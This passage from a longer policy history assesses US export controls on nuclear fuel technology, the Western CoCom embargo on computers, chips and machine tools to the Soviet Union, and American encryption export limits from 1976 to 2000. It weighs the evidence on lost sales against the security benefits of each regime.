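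The decline has also weakened the controls. In 1974 Washington could threaten to withhold fuel because few countries could buy it elsewhere. By 1980 GAO was calling reliance on enrichment to influence other countries "outdated and unrealistic". Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* (2014) gives the industry's relative decline as one reason to doubt that the United States could persuade others to accept stricter terms. As customers left because of American conditions, Washington became less able to impose conditions on others.

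### Whether the controls slowed the spread of weapons

The controls were meant to prevent countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and doing so might justify the lost sales. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that controls on centrifuge technology could no longer do this. He studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to determine what resources each programme had needed and whether existing policies would have stopped it.

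Kemp's answer to the second question was no, according to MIT News. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). In his account, lack of access to technology stopped holding countries back in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and has changed little, while ordinary industry in developing countries has improved enormously. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) draws on Kemp's article to describe a plant that could make enough material for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it in a space the size of a school cafeteria, for perhaps $20 million in 2014.

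If many states could build centrifuges but few have built bombs, most have chosen not to build bombs. Kemp concludes that governments should do more to reduce demand for nuclear weapons. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins took the argument seriously but doubted that one article would settle a dispute that has divided American specialists since 1945.

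Kemp's evidence is stronger on whether controls can stop a programme than on how long they delay it. A government may be able to build centrifuges without outside help and still take ten years longer than if it could import them. His cases are also countries that tried to develop the technology, so they provide little evidence about any government that the controls deterred from trying.

The history of Abdul Qadeer Khan's network offers evidence for both sides. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor to Urenco, where he copied centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers. Pakistan then bought parts from European companies, and its weapons programme succeeded. From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using middlemen and workshops in countries with weak export rules, including a factory in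 Malaysia. Export controls did not stop him, and the designs leaked from Urenco, one of the companies that gave customers an alternative to American fuel. However, Urenco existed before 1974, so neither the order-book closure nor the 1978 Act gave Khan that opportunity.

Khan's customers had less success than he did. Libya bought thousands of centrifuge parts but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003. Iran obtained designs in 1987 but did not enrich uranium at its Natanz site until 2006. These delays are evidence against the idea that almost any state can master enrichment quickly. Export controls probably contributed by forcing both countries to buy piecemeal and in secret, which sometimes left them with faulty parts. Poor management and political hesitation also slowed them, and no one has convincingly shown how much each cause contributed.

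The date of Pakistan's first nuclear test is a poor guide to when it became able to build a bomb. In 1981 GAO cited estimates that Pakistan might test one within a year or two, but it did not do so until 1998. Pakistan probably had the means by the late 1980s, so much of the delay was political restraint. The United States was also inconsistent, cutting off aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's imports of enrichment equipment, then offering to restore it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

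Joint restraint on reprocessing has a better record. France agreed in 1976 to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but backed out two years later under American pressure and announced that it would withhold the technology from other countries too. Pakistan did not have a reactor for making weapons plutonium until 1998. By then it had put most of its effort into centrifuges, so although the French decision delayed the plutonium route, it is less clear whether it delayed Pakistan's first bomb.

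This part of the policy also cost the United States little, because France refused to sell the same items and so took no sales from it. Carter's halt to reprocessing at home and the American veto over customers' spent fuel were less worthwhile, because other suppliers did not adopt them and they gave buyers such as Iran a reason to go elsewhere. Washington seems to have given up a modest number of sales and did delay proliferation in some countries, but nobody has measured the delay. A government that puts a very high value on keeping even one more country from getting nuclear weapons could reasonably make that trade again, though it would have less leverage than in 1974.

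## The Western embargo on computers, chips and machine tools to the Soviet Union

Between 1949 and 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members agreed on which computers, electronics and machine tools none of them would sell. This was meant to keep them from losing orders to one another, as American reactor makers had lost some to European firms that offered easier terms. The Soviet Union stayed behind in computers and chips for the whole period, but historians disagree about whether the embargo or the Soviet economy was the main reason.

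### How CoCom worked

CoCom was a "gentlemen's agreement" without a binding treaty. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), its members kept it informal because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade. The members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to seventeen. A related body, ChinCom, handled exports to China.

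Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of controlled technologies, which covered computers and software, telecommunications, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. Their decisions applied to all members at the same time, and each government then licensed its own exporters. Governments could approve exports of the least sensitive items to the Soviet bloc at their own discretion. For anything more sensitive, a government had to ask the other members for an exception and argue that the item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use.

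Lind and Mastanduno judge that the system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members concentrated on a narrow set of militarily significant goods. During the détente of the 1970s, members requested thousands of exceptions a year. The United States increased its own requests, which encouraged the others, and some members ignored the rules altogether.

### How Soviet intelligence collected Western technology

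The Soviet Union got around the embargo by legal and illegal means. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the country bought uncontrolled goods openly, learned about new technology through scientific agreements and used its intelligence services to get classified or controlled items. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons research and production, directed the effort.

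In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western equipment and improve Soviet production of chips. Lind and Mastanduno report that by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents around the world were collecting technology. Some sixty worked from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred from the embassy in Tokyo. John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 per cent of the Soviet Union's militarily significant Western technology.

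A few American officials had suspected a large programme during the 1970s but could not document it. In 1981 French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel code-named Farewell. *The Farewell Dossier* (Weiss, 1995) reports that he photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents on the programme. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov that summer.

The documents show that the Soviet programme met more than 3,500 requests for specific hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. A panel of the US National Academies used them in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), but warned that their authors may have exaggerated their success to please superiors. In a chapter of that report, *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, the panel drew on three further figures:

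- About 70 per cent of the Western items that Soviet collectors targeted and obtained were subject to some export control.
- Collectors met only about a third of their requirements each year.
- Western intelligence estimated that they paid at least twice the market price for goods they bought illegally.

The 70 per cent figure does not prove that the embargo failed, even though it was the same in 1976–1980 and 1981–1985 and Western governments tightened controls between the two periods. Collectors had most reason to go after items that the Soviet Union could not simply buy, so controlled items would make up most of what they obtained even if many attempts failed. The unmet requests are better evidence of delay, though some may have been unrealistic. The panel concluded that controls made acquisition slower and more expensive but rarely stopped it completely. It did not know how far the delays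 had held back Soviet weapons.

### Estimates of the lead in microelectronics

Chips were important for both computers and weapons, and Soviet collectors sought them through every channel. A smuggling ring run by Werner Bruchhausen supplied semiconductor equipment from 1977 to 1980, and in 1983 smugglers diverted American VAX computers. Firms based in the United States and West Germany helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics.

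Officials who worked on export controls made the two best-known estimates of the American lead. One of them, Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on the Soviet electronics sector had contributed to a lead of about two to five years. As Lind and Mastanduno report it, this figure is the whole lead. The part due to controls would be smaller, since American firms would have had some lead without them.

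The Defense Department later estimated, using the Farewell documents, that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The documents recorded what Soviet collectors had obtained. To estimate how much this had shortened the lead, the department also had to judge how well Soviet factories could use the acquisitions and how fast they would have advanced without them.

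The two estimates are hard to reconcile. A steady fall from 11 years in 1975 to 5 in 1985 would put the lead at about nine years in 1978, nearly twice the top of Mountain's range. The officials may have measured different things, such as the best chip a laboratory could make and the chips factories produced in quantity. Both estimates also served their sources' interests, since Mountain's made the controls he ran look useful and the later one made leaks look dangerous when the department wanted stricter enforcement. Neither is strong evidence of how many years the controls added to the lead.

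The CIA gave the later estimate some support when it reported in 1982 that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. But the CIA was also part of the campaign against Soviet collection and relied on much the same kind of intelligence.

### Machine tools for submarines and missiles

The effect of a single sale is easier to trace for machine tools, which shape metal parts to fine tolerances. The best-known case began when French firms sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in breach of CoCom's rules. The French government later said that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that détente had been "in vogue" at the time.

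Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had refused Soviet requests for similar equipment but reconsidered after learning about the French sales. In the early 1980s, it and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling machinery. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Norwegian officials recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian facility, and Japanese officials registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not control. The suppliers kept updating and adjusting the software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984.

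The Japanese and Norwegian machinery went to a shipyard in Leningrad, which made quieter propellers for Soviet submarines. American intelligence analysts discovered the new propellers in 1987. Lind and Mastanduno write that NATO's sensors could not track the submarines that used them. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from this machinery, because the Soviet Union already had similar machines from France.

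The United States imposed sanctions on Kongsberg and penalised Toshiba, a much stronger response than it had made to earlier smuggling. Galeev and Sastry attribute this partly to American fears of Japanese competition and partly to how brazen the sale was, since the sellers had not sent the goods through a third country. Paul Freedenberg, a Commerce Department official, told the Multinational Monitor (1987) that Japan and Norway had then begun to strengthen their controls.

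The Nixon administration had earlier allowed a US company, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings. The machines probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance systems of ballistic missiles. The two cases show that the Soviet armed forces could benefit from a small number of well-chosen machines, even when most of the economy lagged far behind.

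### Would the Soviet Union have lagged anyway?

Philip Hanson's study of Soviet trade in Western technology concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay progress. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, attribute the technology gap mainly to the Soviet system. They note that Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, yet the gap did not close. They also report that studies that looked for an effect of the controls on Soviet development found no substantial evidence of a large one.

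One explanation is that the Soviet Union struggled to use, spread and build on the technology it acquired. A factory that obtained a Western machine still needed trained staff, spare parts, reliable suppliers and a reason to change how it worked. Installing new technology could make Soviet managers miss their production quotas. They answered to central planners, so they had little reason to worry about customers or competitors. New methods spread slowly because different industries had few direct links with each other.

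Copying also took time. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western-style plant, the technology had advanced. Soviet organisations also competed with each other for smuggled goods. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another.

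The Soviet chemical industry is a useful comparison because Western firms openly sold it equipment and gave it technical help. Hanson found that the first wave of imports left the industry dependent on more imports instead of helping it learn to build its own plants. In one case, managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it said to use both hands and turn three times counterclockwise. Since plentiful Western equipment did not make the chemical industry self-sufficient, lifting the embargo on computers would probably not have closed the gap in computing either.

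Despite the absorption argument, the embargo could have delayed Soviet weapons even if it made little difference to the average factory. Soviet military industry had the best scientists, equipment and funding, and Lind and Mastanduno consider it reasonably capable of innovation. New technology spread worst in the civilian economy. Hanson saw both problems, so he disagrees with Levin and colleagues partly about how much weight each deserves. Levin and colleagues accept focused controls on sensitive military technology as necessary and mostly criticize broader ones.

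The embargo may also have contributed to the Soviet Union's poor absorption of Western technology. Levin and colleagues note that the country often acquired finished products without the knowledge needed to run, maintain or develop them. Smuggled machines rarely came with the training and service that legal customers received. The submarine case supports this explanation, since the suppliers kept the software working after delivery. The chemical industry is evidence against it, because the industry remained dependent despite having legal access to suppliers.

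The Defense Department's own figures are difficult for both sides to explain. If stolen technology cut the American lead by six years in a decade, Soviet chip-makers must have absorbed it rather well. If they absorbed it badly, the department either overestimated the fall in the lead or credited espionage with progress that had other causes. Levin and colleagues observe that the gap persisted, but this does not settle the matter, because a gap that shrank from eleven years to five would also have persisted.

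Histories of individual items could help separate the effects of the embargo from those of the Soviet economy. Researchers could trace when Soviet officials requested an item, when it arrived and when it appeared in a weapon. The embargo mattered if late arrivals led to late weapons, but Soviet industry's difficulty in using the technology was the bigger problem if items sat unused after they arrived.

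Comparisons with uncontrolled industries, or with years of looser rules, are less reliable for chips. Chip technology changed much faster than chemical technology, so late access to it may have mattered more. CoCom predates the integrated circuit, so the West never traded chips freely with the Soviet Union, and even the relaxed rules of the 1970s kept many restrictions.

Soviet economic failings probably explain most of the gap in civilian computing, and the embargo probably delayed particular weapons. Nobody has convincingly estimated by how long.

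### Why the lists grew

Western governments meant to restrict only goods of military importance, but the lists tended to expand, partly because civilian technology increasingly contributed to military strength. In 1976 the Bucy Report, produced by a Defense Department task force, argued that the United States should protect the knowledge needed to design and make products more than the products themselves. The department then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. This approach brought more civilian technology under control because it is harder to separate the civilian and military users of knowledge than those of a finished machine. The Bucy Report even argued that ordinary commercial computers should be controlled because using them would improve Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

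The Carter and Reagan administrations also used export controls to respond to Soviet behaviour, restricting goods after the trial of a dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. CoCom allowed the export of some of these goods, such as oil and gas equipment and common computer products. American companies complained about "light switch" diplomacy because they could not predict which contracts they could fulfil. Allied governments objected to using a security embargo as a political weapon.

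Domestic politics made it easier to add items to the embargo list than to remove them. Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan in 1979 used trucks from the Kama River plant, which had Western equipment. Members of Congress who opposed détente publicised the connection, and officials learned that approving a sale could cause them more trouble than refusing one. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers even though, as The Economist remarked, anyone could buy them "at a thousand different places".

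As the lists lengthened, officials had less time for the items that mattered. In 1985 about 40 per cent of American manufactured exports, excluding military equipment, needed a specific government licence. The National Academies panel found that 90 per cent of applications were for sales to non-communist countries. It also found that a third of these were for goods CoCom members could export at their own discretion, even to the Soviet bloc. Licensing officials spent about as long on trivial goods as on sensitive ones. An American customs officer abroad told the panel that officers spent most of their time "chasing after PCs".

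### What American firms lost

The 1987 panel asked the consultant William Finan to estimate the cost of the controls. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put it at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs for 1985.

| Component | Estimated loss in 1985 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Sales to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Administrative costs | 0.5 |
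| Research and development spending | 0.5 |
| Value of refused licences | 0.5 |
| Profits | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **9.3** |

The largest figure depends on evidence from one small industry. The US government had loosened and then tightened its interpretation of the shared rules on analytic instruments, and Finan used these changes to estimate that the controls reduced exports of the instruments by 7 to 12 per cent. He then applied a 10 per cent loss to all goods that American firms shipped under individual licences to CoCom countries other than Canada. For other Western destinations, he adjusted the rate using interviews and his own judgement. He assumed half the rate for goods under bulk licences and a tenth of it for goods that needed no specific licence. He described the result as an "order-of-magnitude estimate".

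Finan assumed that American firms could have won about a tenth of the $14.4 billion of manufactured goods that European and Japanese firms sold to the Soviet bloc without a specific licence. Buyers avoided American suppliers even for these goods because spare parts or training might later require a licence. When he counted only goods that did need a licence, the estimated loss fell to $0.1 billion.

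These figures measure the cost of American rules that were stricter than the allies'. Finan compared the existing system with one in which all CoCom members applied the same controls, so he did not count most of the sales lost to controls they shared. Four-fifths of the lost sales he counted were to Western countries, where customers could avoid American paperwork by buying elsewhere. One American company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 medical research instrument to Eastern Europe. During that time a German competitor sold several similar systems to the Soviet bloc.

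Finan's total could be too low or too high. He left out long-term damage to customer relationships and the sales of foreign firms that used American components. But he added lost research spending and profits to the lost sales that would have paid for some of them, so he counted part of the money twice. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* (2000) also points out that lost sales usually exceed the loss to the economy, because workers and factories that lose one order can often make something else. The report cites estimates of $500 million to $14 billion for the annual economic loss from export controls in later years.

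Finan estimated that the five most affected American industries lost 1 to 2 per cent of their total research spending, which is the figure most relevant to the American technological lead. If progress slowed in proportion, a decade of such losses would set these industries back by about one to two and a half months. This calculation is rough, and the damage would be greater for firms in close competition with Japan or Europe. Still, it suggests that the embargo slowed the United States much less than it slowed the Soviet Union, even on a modest version of Mountain's estimate.

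The panel's critics thought it had the balance wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987) reported that Stephen Bryen of the Defense Department called the controls "a very effective program" and said that weaker ones would hand the Soviet Union American technology. For a 1985 study of the controls' benefits, sponsored by Bryen's department, experts examined 79 refused applications to export important technology directly to the Soviet bloc. They estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6–13.3 billion over 13 years and cost NATO $7.3–14.6 billion in extra defence spending.

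The study did not check whether the Soviet Union obtained the technology elsewhere or could have used it, and the National Academies panel asked for the underlying data but did not receive them. These savings also should not be weighed against Finan's much larger estimate of annual losses, because the two estimates cover different trade. The Defense Department study looked at direct sales of the most sensitive goods to the Soviet bloc, while most of the losses Finan estimated came from restrictions on selling less sensitive goods to friendly countries. If both estimates are roughly right, as they could be, Washington could have removed many restrictions on Western trade and kept most of the security benefit.

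The panel took a similar view. It supported the embargo and agreed that the United States had needed to strengthen it in the late 1970s, but thought the government was in danger of "overcorrecting". In 1991 another National Academies panel found that American industry's complaints about export controls came almost entirely from rules that the allies did not share. Its computer specialists added that trying to control widely available computers hurt American firms and made the rest of the system less credible.

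### Quarrels among the allies

The United States tried to close the gap between its own rules and its allies' by controlling what foreign companies did with American products and technology. No other CoCom member imposed such re-export controls, and most refused to help enforce them, citing sovereignty. Companies headquartered in the United States and their affiliates made about 90 per cent of re-export applications by value. The National Academies panel inferred that independent foreign firms either did not know the rules or did not take them seriously.

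The worst dispute was over a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and tried to make British, French and West German firms break their pipeline contracts. European governments told the firms to honor them. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said that the policy was causing layoffs and that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The United States eventually backed down, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

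Freedenberg told the Multinational Monitor in 1987 that threatening the allies was a poor way to stop leaks. If Washington cut off technology to Western Europe because of its weak controls, he said, European firms could make most of the goods themselves or buy them from Japan. The Soviet Union would still get them, and American exporters would lose their European customers. He preferred to help the allies improve their controls.

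CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and has a common control list but no agreed target. Each member decides for itself whether to allow a sale. When the United States later limited supercomputer exports, it could no longer rely on a joint embargo to keep other suppliers from selling.

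## US restrictions on exporting encryption, 1976 to 2000

CoCom's members also restricted encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. They treated it as a munition, and the United States still did after banks and software companies began to need it. The US government mainly wanted to remain able to read foreign messages, so it restricted sales even to friendly countries. American firms complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors. The evidence of lost sales is convincing for specialist security companies but weak for the software industry as a whole.

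### Why key length mattered

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. Anyone without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) estimates that a personal computer in 1992 could crack one in about a month. A 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many values, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years. A 128-bit key would have taken it about 26 trillion trillion years. Better hardware later made it practical to search for 56-bit keys, but not 128-bit ones. By 1998 a machine costing $250,000 had found a 56-bit key, according to a government advisory panel's report reprinted in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). These figures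 assume that the encryption program is well designed, so an attacker has no faster method than trying every key.

### From munition to ordinary product

The State Department regulated encryption exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 (Wolfe, *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, 1998). Exporters had to name the final customer for each sale, which was difficult for companies that sold through shops and resellers. The law did not require officials to ask whether the buyer could get a similar product elsewhere.

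Commercial demand for encryption grew after 1977, when the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with a 56-bit key, to protect its sensitive but unclassified data. Academics were also developing public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and advised on export licences, worried about this research. Officials wanted to control it in the way the Atomic Energy Act let them control nuclear data. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers.

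The government then relied on export rules, which also affected encryption inside the United States. Diffie and Landau write that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Companies that sold a separate, stronger version to Americans faced extra expense, had to make it work with the weaker one, and revealed to foreign customers that they were getting the inferior product. Many companies therefore sold the same weak, exportable encryption at home.

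In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on faster export approval for software with keys of up to 40 bits. Exporters could generally sell DES only to banks and to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The next year, the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, a stronger 80-bit standard with a built-in way for the government to read messages, but few people adopted it.

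The administration then offered looser export rules in exchange for "key recovery", under which a third party would hold a spare key that police could obtain with a court's approval. The table shows how the limits changed.

| Date | Main change for commercial encryption |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Faster approval for keys of up to 40 bits |
| December 1996 | 56-bit exports for two years if the company promises to develop key recovery |
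| December 1998 | 56-bit exports without that promise; longer keys for uses such as banking, insurance and health care |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length for most buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries that Washington listed as supporting terrorism |

In 1996 President Clinton also moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, but exempted it from their usual foreign-availability rules. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, he had determined that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not reveal the facts about foreign availability without exposing classified information.

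The move did not immediately make licensing faster. In 1995 the State Department had approved routine applications in less than a week on average. The advisory panel found in 1998 that the FBI and the NSA were taking the full 30 days the new rules gave them, and often 90. As a result, some American companies missed deadlines for foreign contracts.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, even the January 2000 rules kept the technical review and some post-export reporting. In October 2000 the Commerce Department loosened the rules further for exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

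### Why published code escaped the controls

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year, then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press meanwhile published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government did not challenge the publisher's implicit claim that the constitutional right to free speech protected the book, so readers abroad could scan it and rebuild the program.

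Officials took the same position in another case, letting a programmer export a book of encryption code but not a diskette containing the same code. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court because he wanted to publish his own encryption software. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that the licence requirement unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the judges ruled again. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code online.

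The courts therefore left the constitutional question open. In practice, export controls could not keep strong encryption from a foreign government or criminal group that sought it, because a single copy of a program, unlike a machine tool, can supply the world. The controls could still affect what most people used, because few customers would scan a book to replace the encryption that came with their browser.

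### What the market studies found

Walker (1993), who ran an American security company and testified for a software trade association, told Congress that researchers had found 264 foreign encryption products from 21 countries, 123 of which used DES. His company ordered several, and they arrived within days. Officials replied that the existence of foreign products did not show how much business American firms were losing.

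The Commerce Department and the NSA then studied the market themselves, finishing in 1995 and publishing a declassified version in January 1996. Reinsch (1996) wrote in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* that staff at 31 American embassies reported on local demand and the American share of sales, and that NSA specialists tested 28 foreign products. The Commerce Department also sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies, but only 36 replied, which Reinsch called disappointing. He concluded that many firms were unwilling or unable to quantify their losses.

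The results differed sharply between two kinds of software:

- **General-purpose software**, such as word processors and databases, was overwhelmingly American and had few viable foreign competitors. Customers cared mainly about what the software did, so the controls had had a minimal effect so far. Companies nevertheless feared that foreign firms would use stronger encryption to win customers from them.
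- **Specialist security software** faced competition from Britain, Germany and Israel. Many American makers sold only at home, because buyers would not accept a weakened version of a product whose main purpose was security.

In about half the countries, people the embassies consulted believed the controls had reduced the American market share. The NSA also found that some foreign products were less secure than their makers claimed. Customers could not tell and sometimes chose these products over American ones that looked weaker, according to a press release in the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*. The NSA had an interest in keeping the controls, so its judgement of foreign quality deserves some caution. Its admission that the controls harmed specialist firms is more credible because it ran against that interest.

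Also in 1996, a National Research Council committee recommended loosening the controls gradually but keeping some. Its members were specialists in law, intelligence and computing, and its chair was Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state. According to Hoffman and colleagues' summary of its report, the committee thought that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It considered DES acceptably secure at the time and wanted the government to allow its export.

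In 1999 Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, with Britain (139) and Germany (104) making the most. At least 167 used algorithms with longer keys than DES, most commonly Triple DES, which applies DES with two or three keys. The researchers were updating a survey from December 1997, and searched the web and trade publications and asked on specialist mailing lists. Their three-week search found 149 products that were not in the earlier survey.

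These counts show that buyers had many alternatives, but they are a poor measure of foreign growth. The 1993 survey left out voice and fax encryption, and later researchers may have found older products that it had missed. The counts also gave every product equal weight, however many customers it had. The 1997 list included 963 American products and 656 foreign ones.

In their survey, Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average, but the Bureau of Export Administration maintained that American encryption was generally superior. Both had a stake in the answer. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the survey, and some of the researchers worked for an American security company. Any difference in quality had a limited effect on sales because, as the bureau conceded, few customers checked the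 quality of the encryption before buying.

Hoffman and colleagues presented the survey to Congress in June 1999, three months before the administration announced it would remove most of the limits on encryption exports. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the survey as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules. The survey may have helped, but the administration had been loosening the rules since 1996.

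### Foreign companies that gained

The best evidence that a foreign company benefited comes from Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994. The advisory panel reported that Brokat had entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape or Microsoft browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, 250 employees and an office in the United States. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, but offering a feature that American competitors could not export had helped Brokat sell a much larger product.

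Baltimore Technologies, which had its headquarters in London and roots in Ireland, sold WebSecure, a program that added 128-bit encryption to browsers limited to 40 bits by US export rules. The rules created the need for WebSecure but account for less of the company's wider success, since it also sold tools for managing digital identities and claimed customers in more than forty countries.

Other foreign firms used the rules in their advertising. JCP, a British company, called American export versions "crippled", and Cybernetica in Estonia promised long keys and no back doors. The panel thought the campaign for key recovery had made such claims easier to believe, because European competitors and governments told customers that all American encryption let the US government read their data. India's defence research organisation warned in 1999 that exported American products were too weak for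 reliable use, and an Indian government commission considered making the country's banks buy local security software.

Some foreign success had little to do with the controls. Check Point, an Israeli company, was the leading seller of firewalls in 1997, with 23 per cent of the market. In early 1999 it earned 45 per cent of its revenue in the United States, where American competitors could sell encryption of any strength, so the export rules cannot easily explain those sales.

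American firms also helped to build foreign expertise. Walker's company made a 40-bit version of its email software but could not find a buyer at home or abroad. It then hired British scientists to write a version with DES in Britain, which it expected to be able to import into the United States. Other American companies formed partnerships with foreign suppliers that added strong encryption to American software. The panel listed German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli firms among those that benefited.

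### Did the controls hand the market to foreigners?

Walker's examples of lost business included a $60 million sale of network equipment and two sales by a large computer company, together worth about $80 million. In each case encryption was only one part of a larger system, so a company could lose the whole order because of a rule about encryption. These reports were unverified and came from firms that wanted the rules changed, but companies could plausibly have lost sales this way, and the examples resemble what happened with Brokat.

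The losses appear much smaller in government figures. In fiscal 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration received 1,753 encryption applications and approved 1,575 of them, worth about $2 billion. It denied only 13, worth about $2 million, and returned another 165, worth about $378 million, without a decision. But companies that expected a refusal often did not apply, and some customers had stopped asking American firms for bids, so the refusals give only a minimum for lost sales, and the total is unknown.

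The United States kept its lead in software despite the controls. American companies held 75 per cent of the world market for packaged software in 1993, according to Walker, and the bureau saw no serious threat to their dominance in early 1999. They continued to dominate after 2000. This is strong evidence against the claim that the controls caused American companies to lose the software market to foreign competitors. It is much weaker evidence about the smaller security market, where American companies might have done better without the controls.

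The harm stayed small partly because encryption software made up 1 to 3 per cent of the software market at the time of the 1996 study, and people rarely chose a spreadsheet for its encryption. The worst period was also short, because online banking and shopping made encryption much more important in the later 1990s and the government removed most of the limits in January 2000.

The liberalisation may also have prevented a larger loss. If encryption had become a basic requirement for all commercial software while Americans could offer only 40 bits, other companies could have followed Brokat's example. The panel feared this would happen across electronic commerce, but internet banking was the only field where it said this had already happened. The policy change plausibly averted some harm, but how much depends on a forecast that nobody could test.

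### The government's case

The US government cared more about what its agencies could read than about software sales. Its officials argued that encryption could hide the plans of terrorists, drug smugglers and hostile states. This argument held even though stronger foreign products existed, as long as most people kept using weak American ones.

Diffie and Landau, who criticised the controls, explain that even weak encryption would have hindered intelligence agencies if enough people had used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but when many do, the equipment has to store far more than analysts can use, even if they could break any single message. The agencies therefore gained from anything that delayed the general use of encryption, and the 40-bit limit, which made encryption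 hardly worth having, may have done so.

Encryption spread slowly. Diffie and Landau wrote at the turn of the century that it protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications. They blamed political opposition, but also the technical difficulty of building encryption into communication systems and the need for companies to spend heavily on it before enough people used it to make it worthwhile. The controls probably prolonged the agencies' access, but the public evidence does not separate their effect from that of the technical and financial obstacles.

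The public also does not know what the agencies learned from the messages they could still read, because the government kept that evidence secret. The advantage may have been smaller than the controls' supporters implied. Serious adversaries could obtain PGP or a foreign product, so the weak defaults would have exposed mainly careless targets and ordinary users. Those people can still be valuable sources, because hostile organisations make mistakes and deal with outsiders.

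Other governments cooperated only in part. All the major producers controlled encryption exports to some extent, according to Reinsch, but by 1996 Germany was already approving 56-bit exports to nearly every country. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. This gave Washington the shared limit it had sought on such software, but it abandoned most of its own restrictions a little over a year later.

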